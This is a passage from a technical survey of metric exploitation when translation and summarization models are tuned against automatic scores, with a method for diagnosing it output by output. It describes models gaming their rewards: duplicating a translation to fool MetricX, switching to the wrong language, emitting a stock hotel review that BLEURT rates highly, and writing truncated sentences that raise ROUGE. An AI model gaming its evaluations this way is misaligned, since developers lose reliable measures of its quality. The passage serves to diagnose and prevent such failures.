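| Finnish to English | +0.3 | −3.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 250 |
| German to English | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 | +2.6 | +2.7 | 100 |

A universal translation emerges only if the model is likely to produce it and the metric rewards it. Yan and colleagues found many near-identical hotel reviews in the English–German training data, which explains why the translation model could easily produce such a review. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias, but didn't test this by retraining the translation model or BLEURT without the reviews.

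BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Optimizing German-to-English translation for BARTScore produced long strings of "Mallorca!", probably because repeated words are easy to predict.

BLEU, BERTScore, COMET and UniTE scores all revealed the hotel review as a bad translation. UniTE received the same inputs as BLEURT, so BLEURT's flaw didn't come from leaving out the source. BERTScore and BLEURT both build on BERT, an early pretrained encoder, and their scores usually moved together, but here BERTScore fell sharply. For Chinese, BARTScore rose by 2.4% even as the translations got much worse.

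Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs as the entropy of the sentence frequencies. When all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55, and the references reached that value. The BLEURT-tuned model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58, the same as about 96 equally common sentences. Adding BERTScore or COMET to the reward restored the entropy to 11.55.

### Failures under a newer metric

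These problems persisted with better metrics. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained multilingual models using only source texts, with MetricX-24 as the reward. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several translations of a source text and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their main model was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model built to translate between about 100 languages.

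With MetricX as the only reward, five kinds of failure appeared. The scores below are for single outputs, converted to MetricX's error scale, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst.

| Failure | Example | MetricX error score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated output | A Chinese translation followed by the same translation again | 2.91 |
| Source copied or paraphrased | An English paraphrase where the task called for Chinese | 0.66 |
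| Wrong language | Fluent Portuguese where the task called for Spanish | 1.85 |
| Added content | A Spanish sentence about tuberculosis, with an extra one about antibiotics | 3.11 |
| Missing content | Essential information left out | no example given |

A model can improve its MetricX score by writing its translation twice. In MetricX's input, the reference follows the translation, so the second copy sits where the reference would be and matches the first perfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned to do this in every output, while the 8-billion-parameter models did not.

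GRPO compares outputs for the same source, so the order of their scores matters more than their level. MetricX gave the Portuguese translation a better score than the Spanish one with the extra sentence, and both came from the same English source. For another source, an English paraphrase got a better score (0.66) than Japanese text (3.59) or a Chinese translation with invented details (3.70). If these were the candidates in one group, training would move the model towards not translating at all.

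In LLaMAX, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

*COMET-poly* (2025) reports a version of COMET that also receives other translations of the same source. The extra translations helped most with poor outputs, including copies of the source, wrong numbers, unnecessary explanations and refusals to translate. This suggests that ordinary COMET penalizes these errors too lightly as well.

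### Reading an ablation as a diagnosis

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. First, a translation in the wrong language automatically got the worst score, −25. Then they added a score for word alignment, which gives

$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + \alpha\, \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

for outputs in the right language. An alignment program pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output. $P$ is the share of output words that have a partner, so added content lowers it, and $R$ is the share of source words that have one, so omissions lower it. With $\alpha = 20$, alignment can contribute up to 20 points, nearly as much as MetricX's whole range.

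They trained LLaMAX with each version of the reward and tested it on FLORES-101, an earlier form of FLORES-200. The table gives average scores for translation from and into seven representative languages. The xCOMET scores use references, and outputs in the wrong language count as zero.

| Reward | spBLEU, out of | xCOMET, out of | spBLEU, into | xCOMET, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
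| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| All three parts | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The second row is unambiguous, but the third looks much like the benign cases. Its xCOMET is 5 points higher than the starting model's, and its spBLEU is 3 points lower. (The main results list the starting xCOMET as 62.9, which would make the gain larger.) A team that stopped there could have said the model now translated more freely, as Xu and colleagues said of ALMA-R.

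Liu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to added content. Average length only partly supports this. The outputs in the third row averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references, but the starting model's outputs averaged 83 and had a higher spBLEU. An average doesn't show whether a few outputs were far too long or every sentence was slightly padded.

In the last row, adding the alignment score cut the average length to 65 tokens, raised spBLEU by 5.7 points and lowered xCOMET by only 0.6. Much of the removed text was probably surplus, because xCOMET should have fallen further if that text had carried meaning from the source.

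This is still not proof, because an alignment score also favours word-for-word translation. More literal output would match the references better and raise spBLEU even if the freer version had been just as good. To rule this out, someone would have to compare translations from the third and fourth rows.

### Choosing how much to trust the lexical score

The choice of alignment weight also depended on which metric was trusted. Liu and colleagues trained six models with different alignment weights and scored them on validation data. Lower MetricX scores are better.

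| Weight $\alpha$ | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 5.35 | 71.09 |

They chose 20, the weight with the best spBLEU. They argue that a metric with fixed rules is more reliable for low-resource languages, and that training towards one neural metric may inflate scores on others. Both points are reasonable, but the case for choosing 20 over 5 is weaker than the case for using an alignment score at all. A weight of 5 achieved 80% of the spBLEU gain and the highest xCOMET of the six. Going from 5 to 20 raised spBLEU by 1.4 points and lowered xCOMET by 1.5 points, and nobody compared the translations produced at the two weights.

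spBLEU is also no longer fully held out, because it was used to choose one model from six. The alignment score rewards words copied from the source, since they align well with themselves. This encourages outputs that mix two languages, so Liu and colleagues added a second program to find and mask such passages.

Their independent evidence is better than in most such studies. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge not used in any training step, rose from 57.25 for the starting model to 67.03 for the final one. Native speakers compared the same two models without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, and found the two equal in 34%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%.

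These comparisons support the complete reward, but they don't show how people would have rated the model with only the language check, the one whose metrics disagreed.

### The same scores with opposite explanations

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat a fall in BLEU as evidence of exploitation. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with COMET or CometKiwi as the only measure of quality, BLEU fell quickly. They say the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Li and colleagues trained a model from the same family with COMET in the reward, but they described their lower BLEU as expected.

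Either reading could be right for its own model, since the falls may differ in speed and size. But Ye and colleagues support theirs with training curves, which show scores rather than translations, and one of their captions says quality improved under every reward. When they added BLEU to the reward, BLEU and COMET rose together. Adding BLEU was a sensible precaution, but the result can't confirm their diagnosis, because BLEU would be expected to rise once it was being optimized.

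A downstream task can provide evidence that doesn't depend on any translation metric. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to translate maths problems into English and then solve them, and found that xCOMET was easy to exploit as a reward and weak on languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

The model trained with chrF++ as its translation reward solved 49.0% of the Swahili problems, compared with 46.7% for the model trained with CometKiwi and 45.3% for the one trained with xCOMET. Averaged over the five training languages, the three models were within a point of each other, so the choice of reward mattered mainly where xCOMET was weakest.

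### When success on one difficulty metric doesn't carry over

Exploitation also occurs when the goal is to make translation harder. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English test sentences so that translation systems would do worse on them. One version used Sentinel, a metric that predicts difficulty from the English text alone. Others used CometKiwi to score Italian translations of the text from one or two systems. Rewards for grammar, length and similarity to the original were meant to keep the text usable.

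For both metrics, a lower score means a harder text.

| Text | Sentinel | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | −1.56 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten to lower Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten to lower CometKiwi | −1.95 | 0.48 |

The model trained on Sentinel changed the texts so that Sentinel rated them harder to translate, but according to CometKiwi, the systems translated them slightly better than the originals. The model had learned to merge sentences into one very long one. Long sentences are often difficult, which is presumably why Sentinel's predictions depend on length, but joining sentences with commas didn't make the texts harder to translate. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

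Training on CometKiwi changed Sentinel's scores almost as much as training on Sentinel did, so it did not have the same one-sided effect. This is probably because CometKiwi scored actual translations, so the rewriting model had to cause errors in them or make CometKiwi score them wrongly. Ten German speakers confirmed that the rewritten sentences were harder to translate. On a scale from 1 to 100, they gave German translations of the original sentences 56.5 and translations of the rewritten ones 41.3, even though the rewriting model had trained only on Italian.

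That result applies to the checkpoint at 2,000 training steps. With more training, the translation scores mostly kept falling, as intended, but the text degenerated. By step 3,000, a sentence about Guinness losing its cool had become a string of "high-five", and its translations got the lowest CometKiwi scores of the run. But its Sentinel score, which this version hadn't optimized, rose from −0.95 at step 2,000 to −0.17, indicating an easier sentence. Zogaj and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoint by monitoring variety, grammar and naturalness as well as difficulty.

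One of those checks, an LLM judge, rated the rewritten sentences as more natural than the originals (87 against 82), but human raters found them less natural (60 against 67). The judge was an untrained copy of the model that had written the sentences.

### Telling these cases from benign ones

The size of the drop in a lexical metric distinguishes worse translations from a change of style only when the drop is very large. In the worst cases, BLEU, spBLEU or chrF lost between half and all of its value, which a change of style is very unlikely to cause. Smaller losses can have either cause. ALMA-R lost 15% of its BLEU score when translating from English, and the BLEURT-tuned Japanese model lost 28% although raters were evenly divided. LLaMAX with the language check lost 21% of its spBLEU when translating from the seven languages, probably because it added content.

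A fall in a held-out neural metric is a stronger sign of exploitation. BLEURT fell when the model trained by He and colleagues produced text in the wrong language, and COMET and UniTE fell when a model produced the hotel review. By contrast, BLEURT rose in every translation direction for ALMA-R. A rise is weaker evidence that translations improved. xCOMET rose for LLaMAX with the language check, and most neural metrics rose in the MetricX experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, even though raters found those translations worse.

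How long the optimized score keeps rising may also help distinguish real improvement from exploitation. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, BLEURT peaked within 550 steps in the three directions where the model kept translating, and took at least 1,400 steps in the three where other metrics fell together. An already trained model seems to run out of real improvements quickly, but it can go on exploiting an error in the metric for much longer. The pattern is worth watching for, but six runs on small models are too few to set a threshold.

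How evenly the loss is spread also helps distinguish a change in style from exploitation. ALMA-R's BLEU score fell in every direction out of English, as one would expect from a general change in style, whereas NLLB improved in one direction and collapsed in three. The same contrast appears between outputs within a single language pair, because a change in style slightly lowers the scores of many sentences, while exploitation may reduce the scores of a few to almost nothing.

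The German-to-English team should therefore check individual outputs, not just its average loss of 2 BLEU points. Starting from a BLEU score of 35, it would lose about that much if 57 of its 1,000 outputs were in the wrong language and the rest hadn't changed. Those 57 might hardly affect COMET. If each lost 0.056, as in the test with Ukrainian in place of Russian, the average would fall by only 0.003. A small gain on the other 943 would be enough to produce the team's rise of 0.01.

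## What happened when summarization systems were tuned on a metric

Large changes in a lexical metric are harder to interpret for summaries than for translations. If a translation model loses half its BLEU score, its outputs have almost certainly broken down, but a summarizer can score half as high as a rival on ROUGE and still write the summaries people prefer. A summarizer can also raise its ROUGE score by writing sentences that stop in the middle.

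### Why summaries are harder to score

Unlike a translator, who has to convey everything in the source, a summarizer has to choose what to include. In XSum, a widely used collection of BBC news, articles average about 430 words and reference summaries 23. Two careful writers could pick different facts, phrase them differently and both produce a good summary.

The references are also often poor. XSum's creators used the first sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the text to summarize. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, decided against using XSum because almost 77% of its references contain information that the article doesn't support. The references in CNN/Daily Mail, another standard news collection, are bullet points from the news sites. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked raters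 to score these references and the first three sentences of each article from 1 to 7. The opening sentences averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54. The opening sentences were longer, but adjusted for length they would still have scored 5.68.

A summary can also improve in one quality while getting worse in another. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of six Indian languages rate summaries on four qualities: faithfulness (adding and contradicting nothing), focus (leaving out irrelevant material), coverage (including the main points) and coherence (having sentences that follow from one another). Ratings for the first three tended to rise and fall together, while coherence was more independent. The 29 automatic metrics in the study tracked focus and coverage better than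 coherence. If a team trains on a metric like these, the score may not show that its summaries have become hard to read.

### Training on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) documented this failure in a small neural network trained on CNN/Daily Mail. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling each word from its predictions and another by always choosing the most probable word. Both summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower.

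They compared this model with one that had only learned to predict the reference summaries, and with a mixed model that minimized

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss based on ROUGE-L and $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the reference. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.9984, to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had produced them.

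| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prediction only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of a motor racing report included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended in stray words and full stops. That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's scored 44. The tuning had exploited a lexical metric, the kind that often gave warning of exploitation in the translation cases.

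The problem was partly visible in ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word runs. The reward-only model gained 3.6 points on ROUGE-L and 0.9 on ROUGE-2, while the mixed model gained 1.4 and 1.0. So the reward-only model's extra 2.2 points on ROUGE-L came with no extra gain on ROUGE-2. Scattered words can raise ROUGE-L, which allows gaps between matching words, but they rarely form the same pairs as the reference. Changing the reward to ROUGE-2 didn't solve the problem, because the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

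The mixed model shows that a ROUGE reward can be compatible with better summaries if something else keeps the language normal. But its lead over the model without a reward is modest, and the raters didn't score faithfulness. In the racing example, the mixed model wrote a readable but false sentence: "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

### Training on a model of human preference

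Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would choose. They trained it on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and eventually released about 65,000 such comparisons. Then they used reinforcement learning to maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The second term lowers the reward when the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, makes a summary much more probable than the starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ did. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move further from the starting model.

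With a suitable $\beta$, this worked well. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate references. The models trained on preferences had slightly lower ROUGE scores than those trained only to imitate, so human raters confirmed an improvement that a lexical metric did not reflect.

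The improvement didn't come from copying, at least in the larger preference-trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the imitating model of the same size. Summary length explained about a third of the preference-trained model's advantage over the imitating model.

To test how far the reward could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with different values of $\beta$. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually predictions and preferences were negatively correlated. This overoptimization occurred even though the reward model was trained on people's own choices between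 summaries.

The KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the formula, measures how far the output distribution is from the starting model's. It was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model and 250 for a badly overoptimized one. Choosing the best of 512 summaries gives only 5.2. The overoptimized model's summaries were long and full of odd phrases, although they still conveyed the gist of the post. A larger KL divergence doesn't always mean worse summaries. At the same average reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection gave summaries of similar quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved further.

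Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to compare the reward models with ROUGE, choosing among up to 2,048 summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and its best result was substantially worse than that of any reward model. One likely reason is that a summary with a perfect ROUGE score is a copy of the reference, so it could only tie when compared with the reference.

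ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitating model, ROUGE matched a rater's preference 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. When both came from the preference-trained model, it matched only 50% of the time. Those pairs were harder for everyone to judge, and agreement between raters fell from 71% to 60%. But the raters kept about half of their margin over chance and the reward model kept more than half, while ROUGE did no better than chance.

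A team could find flaws in the reward models without doing any training. When someone improved a summary by editing it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time if the edit lengthened it, and people preferred it equally often. If the edit shortened it, the reward model scored it higher 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a reference summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even in a forum for embarrassing stories where nobody was asking for advice.

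### Summaries that people preferred and metrics did not

ROUGE can also rank a better system far lower even when no one has exploited the metric. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared an early GPT-3 model that followed written instructions with T0 and BRIO, a summarizer trained on the reference summaries of CNN/Daily Mail or XSum. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three crowd workers picked the best and worst summaries. The metric scores in the table come from different articles, 500 each from the older CNN/Daily Mail and XSum test sets. Higher is better for every metric.

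| | CNN: BRIO | CNN: GPT-3 | BBC: BRIO | BBC: GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best (%) | 36 | 58 | 20 | 57 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.4 | 24.7 | 41.0 | 20.6 |
| QuestEval | 0.733 | 0.725 | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| QAFactEval | 3.83 | 3.64 | 1.86 | 2.95 |
| DAE | 0.758 | 0.667 | 0.304 | 0.637 |
| FactCC | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.203 | 0.398 |
| Words not in the article (%) | 12.1 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 16.4 |

The four metrics below ROUGE-L are reference-free and score faithfulness. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and check whether the article and the summary give the same answers. DAE and FactCC are entailment metrics, which estimate whether the summary follows from the article.

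GPT-3 scored low on ROUGE mostly because it hadn't learned to imitate these reference summaries. T0 is a useful comparison because it was trained on data from three of the four news collections in the study. It scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-L for those three and slightly lower on the fourth, Newsroom. Yet raters chose GPT-3's summaries as best far more often.

For CNN, three of the four reference-free metrics ranked BRIO above GPT-3, even though Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. For the BBC, three of the four ranked GPT-3 higher, as the raters did. The last row of the table may explain the difference. GPT-3 used more new words than BRIO for CNN and fewer for the BBC, so in both cases most of the metrics gave the higher score to the system that copied more.

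This comparison is between separately built systems, so a team can't use it to work out what happened during its own fine-tuning. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, which may have made raters prefer them. Still, BRIO's ROUGE-L score on the BBC articles was twice GPT-3's, yet raters chose BRIO's summary as the worst for 56% of the articles. Even a very large gap on a lexical metric doesn't establish which summarization system is better.

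### Copying as a way to raise faithfulness

A summary that copies whole sentences from the article rarely contains false statements. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering metric, found that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences departed further from the source wording. A model can therefore raise its faithfulness score by copying more. This isn't quite exploitation, because the copied sentences are faithful, but it doesn't help a team that wanted better paraphrasing.

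Ladhak and colleagues developed a way to separate the two. They measured copying as the percentage of words in a summary that also occur in the article. Then they split the training data into four groups by how much the reference summaries copied, and fine-tuned the pretrained language model BART on each group without trying to improve faithfulness. For 200 articles, three annotators per summary judged whether the article supported it.

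For Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the model trained on the quarter of the data with the least copying took 50% of its words from the article, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 72% of the time. For the model trained on the quarter with the most copying, the figures were 87% and 89%. Plotting faithfulness against copying for all four models gives a control curve, which shows the faithfulness a plain model reaches at each level of copying. A method has improved faithfulness beyond the effect of copying only if it lies above this curve.

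The last column below estimates the height of the curve by drawing straight lines between the four control models.

| System on Gigaword | Words copied (%) | Faithful (%) | Control at the same copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Training filtered by DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

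Loss truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly, on the theory that many of them contain invented facts. The DAE method uses the faithfulness metric DAE as a filter and trains only on the words it classifies as factual. Both methods made BART more faithful but fell short of the control curve. From four candidate headlines, the selector picks the least copied one that a retrained FactCC classifies as faithful, and it ended up above the curve.

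The Gigaword results don't quite support Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that the earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more. Loss truncation raised copying by 3.4 points. On the control curve, that increase corresponds to a faithfulness gain of about 0.6 points, but the actual gain was 3.8. It is safer to conclude that plain training on more heavily copied references would have worked at least as well. With 200 articles, each faithfulness figure has a margin of error of several points, so none of these systems is clearly above or below the curve on this data set alone. On a second data set, of how-to articles, the selector was again above the curve, the DAE method was also above it, and loss truncation was again below.

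Summaries can become more faithful without copying more. When the researchers used the annotators' judgments to choose the faithful headline that copied least from the four control models' outputs, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, with only 64% copying. A team that sees a faithfulness metric rise after fine-tuning should measure copying before and after. If copying rose too, the fair comparison is with a version of the old model that copies equally often. Building the control curve requires references that vary in how much they copy, so the method won't suit every data set.

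### Reference-free metrics and models like themselves

A summarizer maps an article to a summary, and a reference-free metric maps an article and a summary to a score. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that the second can therefore do the job of the first. For an article $x$ and metric $\mathcal{M}$, the output

$$g_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \mathcal{M}(x, y)$$

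is the best possible summary by that metric's standard. A reference-based metric can't be used this way when the system is running, because nobody has written the reference yet.

Deutsch and colleagues tested this with QuestEval. A simple program built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the QuestEval score most, until the summary reached a set length. With no training, these summaries got higher QuestEval scores than every system in two collections of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. In one of them, REALSumm, they were among the worst by ROUGE-2. But no people rated the summaries, and ROUGE-2 is a doubtful measure of quality given the GPT-3 results. The experiment shows that QuestEval is easy to maximize, but not how bad the resulting summaries were.

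Next they used each metric's highest-scoring outputs as references and scored other systems by their similarity to those outputs. For summaries, the resulting system scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with QuestEval's scores. For translation, the correlations were 0.95 for Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, and 0.92 for COMET-QE. So a reference-free metric scores a system largely by how closely its output resembles the metric's highest-scoring output. A system that writes something better than that output can score lower for being different.

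In one German example, a man isn't ill but has a bad "Kater", which can mean either a hangover or a tomcat. Prism-src scored the mistranslation "he has only one powerful cat" at −0.4 and the correct human translation at −1.6, where higher is better. The metric's underlying translation model would make the same mistake, so the metric gives it a high score.

Nearly all the summarization systems also scored above the human references on QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues interpret this as a bias against human writing. That inference is weak for CNN/Daily Mail, because Stiennon's raters also preferred three sentences copied from the article to the references. The bias seemed weaker for COMET-QE, probably because its training data included people's ratings of human translations. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that Sweta Agrawal and others found no sign in 2021 that a system's similarity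 to Prism-src's own translations distorted how Prism-src ranked it.

A second LLM judge may also make the same mistakes as the first. Gehrmann used several LLM judges to assess whether the content of a summary could be attributed to its article. Each judge agreed with the human answer on 70 to 74% of summaries. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89%. Because there were only two possible answers, both disagreed with the human answer on the same 20 to 25% of summaries. If their errors were independent, they would have overlapped on only 7 to 9%. Some of the overlap is probably noise in the human answers, since two people agreed only 73% of the time, but much of it looks like shared error.

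### Summarizers tuned on judges and entailment metrics

More recent studies replace ROUGE with LLM judges or faithfulness metrics, but the quality of that signal still matters a lot. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, collected summaries of 14,000 documents from 13 models and had Llama 3 models judge them in four ways. They built 92,000 preference pairs from each set of judgments and used DPO to tune the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each set of pairs. The first column of numbers gives each judging method's correlation with human scores for single summaries. The other columns give the tuned models' automatic scores, from 0 to 1.

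| Judge and feedback | Correlation with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| 8B judge, one overall score | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| 70B judge, one overall score | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| 70B judge, three scores | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| 70B judge, three detailed scores | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

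Tuning on the weakest judge made the summaries slightly more complete and less faithful. An overall score would have hidden this, because the average of the three qualities barely changed, from 0.632 to 0.628. That judge had seemed adequate at ranking whole systems. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.800, compared with 0.783 for the 70B judge with three scores. But training depends on choices between single summaries, so a metric's accuracy on those choices is a better guide to whether it can serve as a reward.

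The detailed scores, which count faithful sentences and included key facts, gave the best results on all three qualities. Part of that lead was to be expected, because the evaluation measured the same qualities as the feedback. The preference pairs also differed in source, with older models such as BART producing 61 to 81% of the rejected summaries for the three simpler kinds of feedback and 31% for the detailed scores. As in the ALMA-R experiments, a model trained on pairs from different sources may learn to avoid a writing style instead of an error. Song and colleagues therefore can't fully separate the effect of better feedback from that of better-matched pairs.

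In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) avoid this problem by pairing summaries that differ by only a few words, such as a model's two most probable outputs. They score both summaries with two metrics, one that compares the meaning of sentences and another, SummaC, that tests entailment. They keep a pair only if both metrics score the same summary higher, then use DPO to tune the model on the remaining pairs.

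This filter helps only to the extent that the two metrics make errors on different summaries. If each metric picks the right summary 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the filter keeps 58% of the pairs, and 84% of those have the right label. If the metrics always make the same errors, the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 70%.

Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factual accuracy for four models, from BART to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They evaluated the models with AlignScore, FactCC, ROUGE-L, BARTScore and ChatGPT, none of which was used to choose the training pairs. AlignScore and FactCC are entailment metrics like SummaC, so the ChatGPT results are more independent evidence than the scores from those two. Because the two summaries in each pair are nearly identical, the model should also have less to gain by copying more of the source,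 but confirming that would require a plot like Ladhak's.

In their preliminary tests on XSum, BART's AlignScore was 61.9 with a search that tracked several likely summaries at once, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. A team that changes its decoding settings along with its training could therefore mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

Training a model on its own judgments is riskier. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026), a Llama model trained this way fell from 0.361 to 0.229 on a version of ROUGE-L for XSum. Rewarding it for agreement among its own sampled summaries instead raised the score to 0.419. The paper calls self-judging unstable, which is reasonable given the 37% drop. But GPT-3 trailed BRIO by more than that on the same data set, and people preferred GPT-3's summaries, so human evaluation is needed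 before concluding that the Llama model's summaries got worse.

A held-out judge that scores each quality separately can provide better evidence. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to condense information about a person from several sources into a short text. One version exploited its reward, which was based on log-probabilities. The held-out judge, GPT-o1, gave that version's texts lower marks for accuracy and conciseness, and human annotators checked both the marks and the judge's reasons. Separate ratings also exposed the problem in the ROUGE-trained model of 2017.

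However, the choice of judge affects the result. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared automatic faithfulness scores with human annotation of short hotel descriptions. The best methods reached a correlation of 0.67, but some LLM judges consistently marked too many errors and others too few. A team should therefore use the same judge for the old and new models, since switching judges could create an apparent change in faithfulness or hide a real one.

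Reading the outputs can rule out failures that a team already suspects. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic, a reward that a model could exploit by repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no such pattern. If none of the 200 had the fault, its true rate is probably below 1.5%. That figure covers only repeated topic words, and an invented fact in a fluent summary is much harder to spot.

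## Examining and correcting scores output by output

Because an average can hide a few broken outputs, the German-to-English team needs to find which outputs changed its scores. COMET and chrF both score each output separately, so the team can compare how the two scores changed on each one.

### Sorting outputs into quadrants

The procedure needs one optimized metric and one held-out metric:

1. Score the old and the new output for every source sentence with both metrics. chrF suits single sentences better than BLEU, which normally drops to zero when no run of four words matches the reference.
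2. Subtract the old scores from the new ones, which gives two changes per sentence.
3. Plot the change in the held-out metric on the horizontal axis and the change in the optimized metric on the vertical axis.
4. Count the outputs in each quadrant. In two quadrants the metrics agree that the output got better or worse, and in the other two they disagree. Count unchanged outputs separately.
5. Divide each change by its metric's standard deviation and read the outputs where the two results differ most. Then read a few random outputs from each quadrant, because the extreme cases show which errors exist but not how common they are.

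Some disagreement is normal. If the changes are jointly normal and centred on zero, and $r$ is their correlation, the metrics agree on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

of the outputs. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.67 between COMET and chrF across English-to-Chinese translations of the same source, which implies about 73% agreement. For CometKiwi and chrF, the correlation was 0.35, which implies only 61%. A team that finds CometKiwi and chrF disagreeing on four outputs in ten has therefore found nothing unusual. But without a shift in either score, the disagreements should be split about evenly between the two quadrants.

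An ordinary improvement comes close to this estimate. When Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 with the 70-billion one, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of outputs. When the smaller model instead used COMET for MBR decoding, the two metrics still agreed on about 63%. Disagreement had grown only moderately, but in nearly all of these cases COMET now rose while chrF fell. This happened for roughly 33% of outputs, which leaves only about 4% for the opposite pattern and any unchanged outputs.

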